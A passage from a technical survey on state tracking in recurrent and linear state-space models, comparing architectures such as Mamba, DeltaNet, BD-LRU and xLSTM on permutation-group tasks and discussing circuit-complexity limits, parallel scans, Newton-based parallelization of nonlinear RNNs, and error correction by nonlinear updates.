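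The RNN shows nearly the opposite pattern. It tracks S_3 to length 1,000 but fails on Z_60, although its architecture can express both. Shakerinava and colleagues suggest that Z_60 is hard because it has many members, and that other settings or longer training might have helped. Size alone cannot explain the failures, because the RNN also failed on Z_3 × Z_6, which has 18 members, but solved the larger Z_24.

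Shakerinava and colleagues investigated why AUSSM failed on S_3 by starting training from weights near the hand-built solution. When the weights started close enough, the model learned the task and generalised to sequences at least four times as long as those in training. Gradient descent can therefore settle into this solution and keep it, but has difficulty reaching it from an ordinary starting point. They contrast this with Transformers, for which Hahn and Rofin showed that solutions to such tasks are isolated points in weight space.

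### Tracking five objects with swaps

The theorem for diagonal layers does not apply once a transition mixes coordinates. Shakerinava and colleagues note that even blocks of size two would in principle be enough for groups such as A_5. Models trained on these groups mostly use reflections or larger blocks.

A DeltaNet layer with the range [−1, 1] can apply one swap per token, but a permutation that moves all five objects can require four swaps. Grazzi and colleagues therefore trained models on the full group S_5 and on three easier versions of the task. One allowed only swaps and the identity as tokens, another allowed permutations of up to three objects, and the last spread each permutation over four tokens. The swap-only version still has 120 possible answers, because sequences of swaps can produce every arrangement.

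With swaps only, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the range [0, 1] generalised only slightly beyond the training length. Adding permutations of three objects made every model considerably worse, though a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range still generalised well. With four tokens per permutation, the same model worked up to about 200 tokens, or 50 permutations. On the full task, every model's sequence accuracy was already zero before length 30, which is shorter than the training sequences. Mamba did poorly on all four versions of the task with either range.

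Only some of these failures are provably unavoidable. Mamba cannot succeed on any version, because its layers are diagonal. A one-layer DeltaNet cannot succeed on the full task, since repeating a three-object permutation requires counting modulo 3. No theorem discussed so far rules out a solution for a five-layer DeltaNet with the wider range, so its failure on the full task may come from training.

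### Blocks, reflections and the amount of training data

DeltaProduct with four reflections per token can apply any permutation of five objects in one step. Dubinin and colleagues compared it with their block-diagonal model, BD-LRU, in which every entry of a block depends on the current token. BD-LRU normalises each row of a block together with the gate for new input, so that the absolute values of the row's entries and the gate add up to 1. A permutation matrix is the limiting case in which one entry in each row takes all the weight. A block of size five can therefore rearrange five coordinates directly.

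They also tested H-LRU, which combines each coordinate with its own earlier values instead of with other coordinates. The table gives test accuracies, with the number of training samples in the column headings.

| Model | S_3, 10,000 | S_3, 250 | S_4, 50,000 | S_4, 3,000 | S_5, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.000 | 0.316 | 1.000 | 0.368 | 1.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.657 | 0.281 | 0.429 | 0.119 | 0.261 |
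| PD-SSM | 1.000 | 0.273 | 0.569 | 0.154 | 0.347 |
| DeltaNet, range [−1, 1] | 1.000 | 0.264 | 0.507 | 0.138 | 0.140 |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections | 1.000 | 0.279 | 1.000 | 0.136 | 0.140 |
| H-LRU, five earlier values | 0.622 | 0.318 | 0.448 | 0.194 | 0.377 |
| BD-LRU, block size 1 | 0.563 | 0.381 | 0.343 | 0.218 | 0.215 |
| BD-LRU, block size 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.426 | 0.484 |
| BD-LRU, block size 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

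With plenty of data, BD-LRU with blocks of five does as well as the LSTM on all three groups. With little data, it does much better. It solves S_5 with as few as 200,000 parameters.

DeltaProduct scored 0.140 on S_5, but it solved the task when Dubinin and colleagues increased the training data to nearly the amount that DeltaProduct's developers had used. The low score is therefore weak evidence of what the model can express. Reflections can express the same permutations as blocks, but in this experiment they needed more examples to learn them. PD-SSM can also express these permutations, given enough coordinates, but it reached only 0.347.

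H-LRU's transition matrices can have negative and complex eigenvalues, and it solved S_2, but it failed on the larger groups, where looking further back in time did not help. Dubinin and colleagues conclude that for these tasks, how a model mixes its state matters more than which eigenvalues it has. The theorem for diagonal layers supports this, since a single complex diagonal layer cannot track S_3, whatever its eigenvalues.

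### Why two comparisons of Gated DeltaNet disagree

Gated DeltaNet uses one number, β, to control both how much old content it erases and how much new content it writes. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) replaces β with two vectors, one for erasing and one for writing, so the model can treat each coordinate differently. Doubling the range of the erase vector's entries to [0, 2] allows negative eigenvalues.

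The table gives the mean accuracy, in per cent, over three runs for models trained on permutations at sequence length 128 and tested at length 512. KDA (Kimi Delta Attention) is a version of Gated DeltaNet in which each coordinate decays at its own rate.

| Model | S_3 | S_4 | A_5 | S_5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 16.7 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 29.1 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 45.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
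| KDA, β up to 2 | 52.4 | 15.8 | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, erase range [0, 1] | 18.3 | 4.5 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, erase range [0, 2] | 74.2 | 28.6 | 9.7 | 2.8 |

Gated DeltaNet-2 does better than guessing only with the wider range, and with that range it scores highest on every group. But it does not solve any of the groups at this length, and its accuracy on S_5 is below 3%. Hatamizadeh and colleagues followed the DeltaProduct paper's test procedure but did not include DeltaProduct in the comparison.

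Gated DeltaNet does far better on S_5 in *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) than in the experiment by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, probably mainly because the tokens differ. Fujii and Yamakita use only the four swaps of neighbouring objects, each of which takes a single reflection, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues draw tokens from the whole group. Fujii and Yamakita also test on shorter sequences.

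Fujii and Yamakita's own model adds a reflection term to Mamba-3. Once the rotations have moved into the vectors for writing and reading, Mamba-3's remaining transition is a single decay factor d_t times the identity matrix. The new transition is

d_t I − β_t k_t k_t^T,

where k_t is a unit vector that depends on the input and β_t lies between 0 and 2. Two such transitions fail to commute whenever their vectors are neither parallel nor at right angles and neither β is zero.

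They trained on sequences of up to 64 tokens and measured accuracy at the last position. The table gives the mean accuracy over three runs, in per cent. Mamba-3 has the number of layers shown, and the other models each have one. IDS4 is a version of S4 with a dense transition matrix that depends on the token.

| Model | Z_5, length 64 | S_5 from swaps, length 64 | S_5 from swaps, length 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
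| Mamba-3, one layer | 99.93 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Mamba-3, two layers | 100.00 | 5.53 | 1.11 |
| Mamba-3, four layers | 100.00 | 52.86 | 2.28 |
| Mamba-3 with a reflection | 100.00 | 100.00 | 99.61 |
| DeltaProduct, two reflections | 89.78 | 100.00 | 99.28 |
| DeltaProduct, four reflections | 99.48 | 100.00 | 99.87 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 84.44 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| IDS4 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |

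Every swap changes the parity of the arrangement, so only 60 of the 120 arrangements are possible at any given step, and guessing among them gives 1.67% accuracy. Extra layers help Mamba-3 at the training length, but at twice that length even the four-layer model scores close to chance. We would expect this from the theorem, because Mamba-3's rotations act like complex diagonal multipliers, and no number of such layers can track S_5.

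Z_5 is harder than S_5 for Gated DeltaNet, even though S_5 contains a copy of Z_5. A single token in the Z_5 task can move the state around a ring of five, which takes two reflections, while each token in this version of S_5 takes only one. A task's difficulty can therefore depend more on the operation each token requires than on the group's size or whether it is commutative.

Mamba-3 still loses accuracy on long sequences after the reflection is added. In five runs on S_5, its mean accuracy fell to 82.66% at length 256 and 19.61% at length 1,024. Without the rotations, the same model was perfect up to length 512 in all five runs and averaged 91.52% at length 1,024. Swaps do not require rotation, and Fujii and Yamakita suggest that the accumulating angle makes the state depend on position in a way that the task does not need.

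They also trained the models on a version of the cups-and-ball game. Five identical cups stand in a row, and the model is given the ball's position only at the start. It then receives the cups' coordinates as neighbouring cups swap places up to 16 times, and must reach for the cup hiding the ball. Mamba-3 with a reflection succeeded every time, compared with 43.33% for one-layer Mamba-3 and 74.65% for four layers. DeltaProduct succeeded in 99.99% of games. Gated DeltaNet averaged 73.62% over three runs, two of them perfect and one in which the model always chose the middle cup.

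When the speed and timing of the swaps varied, the differences between the reflection models became much larger. After training on up to 16 swaps, Mamba-3 with a reflection found the ball in 87.83% of games with 128 swaps, and the version without rotations found it in 95.74%. DeltaProduct with four reflections fell to 21.81% and Gated DeltaNet to 23.70%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. All these models can represent a swap exactly, so their ability to express the task does not explain the gap.

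## Whether parallel computation is what sets the limit

A classical RNN has to finish each step before it can start the next, even in training, when the whole sequence is available. Linear recurrent models can process all the tokens at once, and some researchers think this is why they fail at state tracking, because certain tasks are inherently sequential. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) made this claim precise. They argue that the "state" of S4 and Mamba is an illusion, because these models have much the same limits as Transformers, which carry no state. Their argument works for permutations of five objects, but it does not explain the failures on running sums.

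### Combining four updates in two rounds

Two numbers, a and b, describe the affine update h → ah + b. Applying h → ch + d next gives h → cah + (cb + d), which is also affine, so two numbers still describe the combined update. A parallel scan can therefore combine updates before computing the states they act on.

In the earlier parity recurrence, an input of 1 replaces h with 1 − h, and an input of 0 leaves h unchanged. The scan handles the input 1, 0, 1, 1 as follows.

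| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Update for this token | 1 − h | h | 1 − h | 1 − h |
| After round 1 | 1 − h | 1 − h (tokens 1–2) | 1 − h | h (tokens 3–4) |
| After round 2 | 1 − h | 1 − h | h (tokens 1–3) | 1 − h (tokens 1–4) |
| State, starting from 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In round 1, the scan combines tokens 1 and 2 and, at the same time, tokens 3 and 4. In round 2, it combines the result for tokens 1–2 with token 3 and, separately, with the result for tokens 3–4. Each round doubles the number of tokens that one update can cover, so with enough processors 1,024 tokens take 10 rounds and about a million take 20. The same method works when a is a matrix, but each combination then requires a matrix product.

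Two steps of a tanh RNN give tanh(w tanh(wh + u_1) + u_2), which does not simplify to a single tanh. The formula gets longer with every step, and evaluating it takes as many sequential steps as running the network.

This difficulty comes from the network's formula, not from the task. For a task with five states, a five-entry table can describe each token by listing which state follows each current state. Two such tables combine into another of the same size, so a parallel scan can run any finite automaton.

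### Two classes of circuits

Complexity theorists measure parallel time with circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. If all the gates at one level work simultaneously, the depth is the time the circuit takes.

The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Each gate may take any number of inputs, and some are threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. In the class NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, and the depth may grow logarithmically with the input length. NC1 contains all of TC0. Most complexity theorists believe it also contains problems outside TC0, but nobody has proved this.

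A sum modulo 5 is in TC0. If each token x is written as x ones followed by 4 − x zeros, the total is the number of ones. One level of threshold gates checks, for every k at once, whether the total is at least k. The total is 18 if the gate for 18 outputs 1 and the gate for 19 outputs 0. A further gate outputs 1 if the total is 3, 8, 13, 18 or any other number with remainder 3. A longer input needs more gates but no more levels, and the same construction works for any fixed modulus.

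Tracking S_5 is probably not in TC0. Barrington proved in 1989 that it is NC1-complete, which means that very simple circuits can translate every problem in NC1 into it, so a TC0 circuit for S_5 would make the two classes equal. Terzić and colleagues explain that tracking is also NC1-complete for every other finite group that does not split into commutative factors, and that it is in TC0 for every finite group that does. S_3 and S_4 do split, so tracking them is in TC0, even though the order of operations matters in both.

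### The argument about S_5

Merrill and colleagues begin by writing out the state of a linear recurrence that starts at zero:

h_t = Σ_j A_t A_(t-1) … A_(j+1) B_j x_j,

where j runs from 1 to t. Each token's contribution passes through all the later transition matrices. A TC0 circuit can add up many numbers, so the question is whether it can also compute the matrix products.

S4 uses the same matrix at every step, and TC0 circuits can compute powers of a matrix of fixed size. Mamba's matrices are diagonal, so each coordinate requires only a product of scalars, which TC0 circuits can also compute. Stacking a fixed number of layers increases the circuit depth by at most a constant factor. Both models therefore stay within TC0, and if TC0 and NC1 differ, neither can track S_5 at every length.

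Merrill and colleagues assume log precision. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends their result to numbers whose length in bits grows polynomially with the input. Both results depend on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. The theorem by Shakerinava and colleagues in the previous section does not need that assumption, but it covers only diagonal models at finite precision.

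The limit matters beyond abstract groups because other tasks also involve permutations. Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game is at least as hard as composing permutations in S_5 if the notation gives only the starting and final square of each move. In their construction, twelve moves swap two pieces and leave the rest of the board unchanged.

### Why this does not explain the failures on running sums

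Sums with a fixed modulus are in TC0, so the argument does not rule out Mamba computing them. It sets an upper limit on what the model can do, and Mamba falls well short of it.

Parallel computation cannot be what stops the original Mamba from tracking parity, because Grazzi and colleagues trained a version with eigenvalues in [−1, 1] that solves parity with the same scan and also stays within TC0.

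Merrill and colleagues also observed failures that their theorem does not predict. They compared three groups with 60 elements each: Z_60, A_5 and A_4 × Z_5, whose elements are pairs with one element from A_4 and one from Z_5. For each sequence length, they looked for the smallest number of layers that reached 90% accuracy. An RNN needed one layer for every group and length. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on the two non-commutative groups, A_5 and A_4 × Z_5, although the A_4 × Z_5 task is in TC0.

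Merrill and colleagues suggest that either these models can express only part of TC0, or a solution exists but is hard to learn. For Mamba, a later theorem by Sarrof and colleagues supports the first explanation. It shows that, in finite precision, a diagonal model with non-negative multipliers cannot track any group with more than one element at every input length.

That theorem also rules out Z_60, but Merrill and colleagues do not report that Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences on this group. They tested each model at the length used in training, so a shortcut that works only at that length would have counted as a success.

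### Dense matrices still allow a scan

The argument about S4 and Mamba does not extend to a linear recurrence whose matrices are dense and change with the token. Such a recurrence can solve S_5 by multiplying a long sequence of these matrices, since a matrix of zeros and ones can represent each permutation. Merrill and colleagues built a model of this kind, IDS4, and proved that one layer of it can recognise any regular language. Each matrix records where its token sends each state, and multiplying the matrices combines these transitions.

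One layer of IDS4 learned all three groups at every length tested. A scan can combine the layer's updates in about log T rounds, so a model can track S_5 and still run in parallel.

The difference between constant and logarithmic depth also matters less in practice than in theory. As *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* points out, circuits with a bounded number of inputs per gate are a better model of real hardware. With such gates, even a TC0 computation takes logarithmic depth, because adding up T numbers requires a tree of additions. Tracking S_5 therefore doesn't require a fundamentally longer chain of steps than parity does. IDS4 needs extra computation within each step, since the scan has to multiply dense matrices.

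### What nonlinear updates add

*Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* ranks recurrent models by the hardest problems they can solve. The table includes RWKV-7, a linear recurrent model that, like DeltaNet, mixes its coordinates by adding a simple term to a diagonal matrix. The last column gives the depth of the best known circuits with two-input gates for an input of length n.

| Model | Class | Circuit depth |
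|---|---|---|
| S4, Mamba | Within TC0 | log n |
| PD-SSM | NC1 | log n |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | PNC1 | Slightly more than log n |
| Nonlinear RNN, log precision | L | (log n)² |
| Nonlinear RNN, polynomial precision | P | No power of log n known to be enough |

PNC1 contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of logarithmic depth that add and multiply whole numbers and then check whether the result is positive. L contains the problems that an ordinary sequential computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and P those it can solve in polynomial time. Each class contains the ones before it and is conjectured, but not proven, to be larger. For inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens, log n is 16 to 20 and (log n)² is 256 to 400. The paper therefore treats logarithmic depth as the limit of efficient parallel computation, which places linear recurrences just about inside the limit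 and nonlinear ones outside.

Every finite automaton is in NC1, so a model doesn't need nonlinear updates to track a fixed number of states. A nonlinear RNN with a fixed number of bits is also a finite automaton. It gains additional power only when its memory can grow with the input and it has to make decisions based on what it has stored.

The paper's example is a version of graph connectivity. The input is a starting node, a list of one-way edges sorted by the node they leave, and a target node. At most one edge leaves each node, and every edge leads to a higher-numbered node. The model has to determine whether a path leads from the start to the target. Suppose the start is node 1 and the target is node 6.

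| Edge read | 1 → 3 | 2 → 5 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node reached so far | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

If the stored node is the one where the edge begins, the update replaces it with the node where the edge ends. Otherwise it changes nothing. For a graph with at most 300 nodes, a linear recurrence could do this with one coordinate per node and a matrix that moves the contents of one coordinate to another. If the number of nodes has no limit, a state of fixed length must instead store the node's number, and checking whether that number equals another is not an affine operation.

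The paper proves that one nonlinear layer with log precision can solve the problem. It also proves that no linear recurrent model with a fixed number of layers can, unless the problems in L have much shallower circuits than anyone has found.

The accompanying experiment trained a nonlinear RNN, DeltaNet, RWKV-7, Mamba and a Transformer on graphs with up to 100 nodes. All five did well on new graphs of that size. On graphs with 101 to 300 nodes, the nonlinear RNN stayed close to perfect and the others got much worse. This fits the theory but is not a strict test of it, because a large enough linear recurrence could handle 300 nodes. The failures may also reflect what the models learned from small graphs.

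In another experiment, on multiplying long sequences of 3 × 3 matrices, the linear models performed differently from one another. When the entries were whole numbers modulo a fixed m, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and the nonlinear RNN were nearly perfect at the training lengths and lost only some accuracy on longer sequences. Mamba and the Transformer did poorly at all lengths, as might be expected of models in TC0.

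### Solving a nonlinear recurrence by repeated guessing

A scan cannot combine tanh updates directly, but it can help to find the states by successive approximation. Lim, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Parallelizing non-linear sequential models over the sequence length*, introduced a method called DEER that begins with a guess for all the states, such as all zeros. Near each guessed state, DEER replaces the nonlinear update f with its tangent, which is affine. A scan solves the resulting linear recurrence, and its solution becomes the next guess:

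new h_t = f(old h_(t-1)) + J_t (new h_(t-1) − old h_(t-1)).

Here J_t is the derivative of f at the old guess for h_(t-1). This is Newton's method for solving equations, applied to the whole sequence at once. For the update h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + 1) with h_0 = 0, the guesses change as follows.

| | h_1 | h_2 | h_3 | h_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one iteration | 0.762 | 0.922 | 0.955 | 0.962 |
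| After two iterations | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| Correct states | 0.762 | 0.881 | 0.894 | 0.895 |

The speed-up depends heavily on the size of the state. Lim and colleagues tested DEER on a GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, with sequences of a million steps. With one state coordinate, the ordinary method took 8.7 seconds and DEER took 15 milliseconds, which is more than 500 times faster. With 64 coordinates, DEER was only about 25% faster. The derivative of a state with D coordinates is a D × D matrix, so the memory for each token grows with D² and the computation with D³. In a more realistic test, they trained a GRU to classify recordings of worm movements with 17,984 time steps each, and DEER cut the training time from more than a day to about an hour.

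Newton's method can also fail to converge when the first guess is far from the solution. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (Gonzalez, Warrington and colleagues, 2024) proves that in exact arithmetic DEER always finds the correct states within T iterations, because each iteration makes at least one more state exact. This guarantee has little practical value because T iterations take longer than running the network step by step, and the intermediate guesses can grow until they overflow. The paper therefore introduces two variants of DEER. Quasi-DEER keeps only the diagonal of each derivative matrix, so the work of each scan grows with D instead of D³. ELK limits how far the guess can move in one iteration, which makes the method more stable, but the work still grows with D³.

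Keeping only the diagonal of the Jacobian works badly when the update mixes coordinates. *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on S_5, with permutation matrices as the transitions. The full Newton method needed one iteration at every length, because linearizing a linear update leaves it unchanged. The diagonal version needed nearly as many iterations as there were tokens.

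For nonlinear updates, the number of iterations depends on whether small changes to the network's state grow or fade over time. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, call a network predictable if they fade, meaning that its largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run rate at which such changes grow, is negative. They proved that the parallel method then takes time proportional to (log T)² at worst. If small changes grow, as in a chaotic system, the method converges too slowly to be useful.

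The proof assumes that any change to the network's state fades over time, whichever state the network is in. A network that tracks parity cannot meet this assumption, because two inputs that differ only in their first token must lead to different states however long they continue. The network can still correct small errors around each of its few states, and the method may well converge quickly in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee fast convergence.

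In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) modified the GRU and LSTM so that the matrices acting on the old state are diagonal, which reduces the memory needed to store the derivatives and the computation needed to multiply them. Three Newton iterations were enough for all the models they trained. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, is linear and needs only one scan. Their software ran up to 665 times faster than a simple step-by-step version. For sequences of 512 tokens, its forward pass through the GRU was 2.6 times as fast as Mamba's. This speed made it possible to train language models with 7 billion parameters.

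Both networks scored 100% on parity with one layer, while Mamba-2 scored 51%. Danieli and colleagues attribute the difference to nonlinearity, but their comparison cannot show this because Mamba-2 also lacks the negative multipliers that let a linear model solve parity.

The diagonal matrices stop the coordinates from mixing within the recurrence, although later layers can still mix them. In *M2RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue that this loses too much expressive power, and they object that nobody can tell in advance how many iterations a new architecture will need. Their nonlinear layers mix coordinates freely but run one step at a time, so some of their networks contain only one such layer to limit the slowdown.

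## Nonlinear updates and the correction of accumulated error

Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues (2024) argue in *xLSTM* that state tracking depends on what they call memory mixing, a feature of the LSTM in which the previous output h_(t-1) feeds back into the gates and the new content. This feedback lets every memory cell affect the others and makes the recurrence nonlinear. DeltaNet also mixes its coordinates, but its update is linear in the state, so it has no memory mixing in this sense.

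The xLSTM family has two kinds of layer. The sLSTM keeps memory mixing and must process tokens one at a time. The mLSTM drops the feedback so that it can run in parallel, with the update

C_t = f_t C_(t-1) + i_t v_t k_t^T,

where C_t is a matrix and the gates f_t and i_t depend only on the layer's current input. Pöppel and colleagues tested two-layer networks on the benchmark tasks of Delétang and colleagues. The table gives scaled accuracies on sequences longer than those in training.

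| Model | Parity | Cycle navigation | Arithmetic without brackets | Arithmetic with brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sLSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| mLSTM | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| One layer of each | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Mamba | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These scores show that memory mixing is enough for parity, but not that it is necessary. The mLSTM multiplies its whole state by one positive number at each step, so it lacks both negative eigenvalues and nonlinearity. Its failure therefore follows from the theorems on positive eigenvalues. Mamba with eigenvalues in [−1, 1] later solved parity without memory mixing.

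The two models cannot count modulo 5, but they may reach 0.86 on cycle navigation by using the plain total, which may also explain Mamba-2's score on arithmetic. Forward and backward steps partly cancel, so the total is typically only about 13 in magnitude after 256 moves, and a decoder can learn the remainders for such a small range.

The rerun by Grazzi and colleagues described earlier did not reproduce the sLSTM's perfect score on arithmetic without brackets. Its best score was 0.787 without brackets, and with brackets it was 0.178 instead of 0.57. The mLSTM again scored 0.04 without brackets. DeltaNet with the range [−1, 1], a linear model, did better than the sLSTM on both tasks. *On Subquadratic Architectures* (Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same institutions as the sLSTM, again reports that xLSTM tracks states well beyond its training length. All these experiments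 compare whole architectures, so they don't isolate the effect of the nonlinearity.

### Nonlinearity within a layer and between layers

A tanh RNN, h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t), multiplies its old state by the same matrix W at every step. Without the tanh, a token could only add to the state and could not determine whether the old state flips, so the layer would fail at parity for the same reason as S4. The tanh removes this limit because its slope depends on the sum of the token's term and the state's term.

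Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, tested whether the tanh has to be inside the recurrence to do this. Their networks read sequences of length 20 and tracked five separate parities, with the bits written as 1 and −1. With tanh inside the recurrence, one layer with fewer than 20 units learned the task. With tanh only between layers, one- and two-layer networks failed, but four- and eight-layer networks came close to zero error with more than 50 units per layer.

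They also prove that when the nonlinearity acts only between layers, no fixed number of layers is enough for all such tasks at every length. Each interaction between a token and the state must pass through a nonlinear function, which moves it up one layer. A running product needs one interaction per token, so the depth or width would have to grow with the length of the sequence. This is consistent with the success of the deeper networks at length 20, since a network with enough layers for 20 tokens can still have too few for 200.

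The theorem applies to layers with a fixed transition matrix. Lizaire and colleagues also trained a second-order RNN, whose update contains products of the input and the state, without any nonlinear function of the state. It solved the task with only five units, one for each parity, and each unit can multiply its state by the incoming 1 or −1. In this report's terms, the model is a linear recurrence with an input-dependent transition matrix, so parity does not require a nonlinear update when the matrix depends on the token.

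### Why an affine update keeps its errors

Nonlinearity may still help in another way, by letting a model correct errors in its state. A trained model's weights are never exactly right, so its state is always slightly wrong. In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) argue that a model must correct these errors as well as represent the right transitions, and they prove that affine updates cannot correct the errors that matter.

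Suppose the vector c_g represents the symbolic state g, for example one of the five remainders. Take a sequence of tokens that returns every symbolic state to itself, such as five 1s in Z_5. If each update is affine, so is their combined effect, F(h) = Ah + b. A model that tracks the states exactly must satisfy F(c_g) = c_g for every g. Subtracting this equation for one state from the same equation for another removes b:

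A(c_g − c_g′) = c_g − c_g′.

The matrix A therefore leaves every difference between two states unchanged, along with every combination of such differences. If an error δ is one of these combinations, then

F(c_g + δ) = c_g + Aδ = c_g + δ,

and the error is still there after the sequence. A is free to shrink errors in other directions, but they do not move the state towards a wrong answer.

The parity recurrence from earlier, in which each 1 replaces h with 1 − h, shows the effect. If something disturbs the state from 1 to 1.1 and the following inputs are all 1s, the next states are −0.1, 1.1, −0.1, and so on. The error changes sign at each step but always has size 0.1.

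The assumption that the states return exactly is less important than it may seem. Every affine map F satisfies

F(c + ε(c′ − c)) = F(c) + ε(F(c′) − F(c)).

If an error puts the state a tenth of the way from the correct vector c to a wrong one c′, the state will still be a tenth of the way between their successors after any number of affine steps. A decay factor shrinks the error, but it shrinks the distance between the correct and wrong vectors by the same factor, and an expanding matrix enlarges both.

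Stacking layers doesn't remove the problem, even though the stack as a whole is nonlinear. The nonlinear function between two layers can clean up the signal that the lower layer passes on, for example by rounding it to 1 or −1. But the cleaned signal isn't fed back into the lower layer's state, so the error there remains.

Chung and colleagues extend the theorem to models in which several vectors represent the same symbolic state, replacing c_g with the centre of each state's vectors. This version requires the centres to be distinct, so it does not cover every encoding.

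Since old errors stay, new ones add to them. If each pass through the returning sequence adds a small error η_j, the total after t passes is

e(t) = e(0) + η_0 + η_1 + … + η_(t-1).

On a circle of radius 1, adjacent states of Z_5 are 1.18 apart, so the decoder may choose a neighbouring state once the error exceeds 0.59. If each pass adds an error of 0.001 in the same direction, the total reaches 0.59 after about 590 passes. If the signs of the errors vary at random, the total typically grows only with the square root of the number of passes and takes about 350,000 passes to reach 0.59. A systematic error in the weights is therefore much more harmful than random noise of the same size.

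### How a tanh update removes an error

A state consisting of a single number alternates between 0.958 and −0.958 under the update h → tanh(−2h). The table compares this update with the affine update h → −h, which can alternate between the same two values. In both cases, a disturbance has moved the state from 0.958 to 0.7.

| Steps after the disturbance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
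| Correct state | 0.958 | −0.958 | 0.958 | −0.958 | 0.958 |
| State under tanh(−2h) | 0.700 | −0.885 | 0.944 | −0.955 | 0.957 |
| Remaining error | 0.258 | 0.072 | 0.014 | 0.002 | 0.0004 |
| State under −h | 0.700 | −0.700 | 0.700 | −0.700 | 0.700 |
| Remaining error | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.258 |

The difference comes from the slope of the update. Near the two correct states, tanh is almost flat, and each step shrinks a small error to about a sixth of its size. Near 0, it is steep, and each step doubles the distance between two states on opposite sides of 0. The update can therefore keep the two correct states apart while pulling nearby values towards them, which an affine map cannot do because its slope is the same everywhere.

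The correction works only for errors that leave the state with the correct sign. If a disturbance moves the state from 0.958 to −0.1, the update pulls it towards the wrong answer.

This one-unit example handles a run of ones. If the input also contains zeros, a tanh RNN needs more units, because its recurrent weight is the same for every token and a single negative weight would flip the state's sign on zeros too.

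### Training to length 60 and testing to 1,000

Chung and colleagues compared affine and nonlinear models on Z_2, Z_6 and S_3. They trained on sequences that grew from length 2 to length 60 and tested on lengths from 100 to 1,000 in steps of 100. For each combination of model, group and depth, they made 81 training runs with different state sizes, learning rates, schedules and random seeds, and reported the best run.

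Their models include two gated RNNs that make a useful pair. Both use the update

h_t = g ⊙ (W h_(t-1)) + U x_t + b,

with a dense matrix W and a gate g between 0 and 1. In the token-gated RNN, g depends only on the token, so the update is affine in the state. In the state-gated RNN, g also depends on h_(t-1), which makes the update nonlinear.

The table gives the longest test length at which accuracy was at least 90%, first for one layer and then for two. An entry of 60 means the model learned the task at the training length but failed at 100, and a dash means training failed.

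| Model | Z_2 | Z_6 | S_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba, range [−1, 1] | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| PD-SSM | 300 / 600 | 400 / 300 | 100 / 60 |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct, two reflections | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
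| Token-gated RNN | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| State-gated RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| tanh RNN | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

The two nonlinear models reached the maximum length in every case, including Z_2 × Z_4 and A_4, where the token-gated RNN reached between 200 and 500.

Several of the affine models' failures can be explained without accumulated error, because the models cannot represent the task. Mamba with the range [−1, 1] cannot count modulo 6 at every length, however many layers it has, and one layer of Mamba-3 or AUSSM cannot track S_3. Failures by models that can represent the task are more informative. Mamba-3 and AUSSM can rotate a state by 60 degrees, yet with one layer they reached only lengths 100 and 200, respectively, on Z_6. Gated DeltaProduct can combine two reflections for each token, which is enough for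 every member of S_3 and every rotation in Z_6, but with one layer it reached only length 400 on both.

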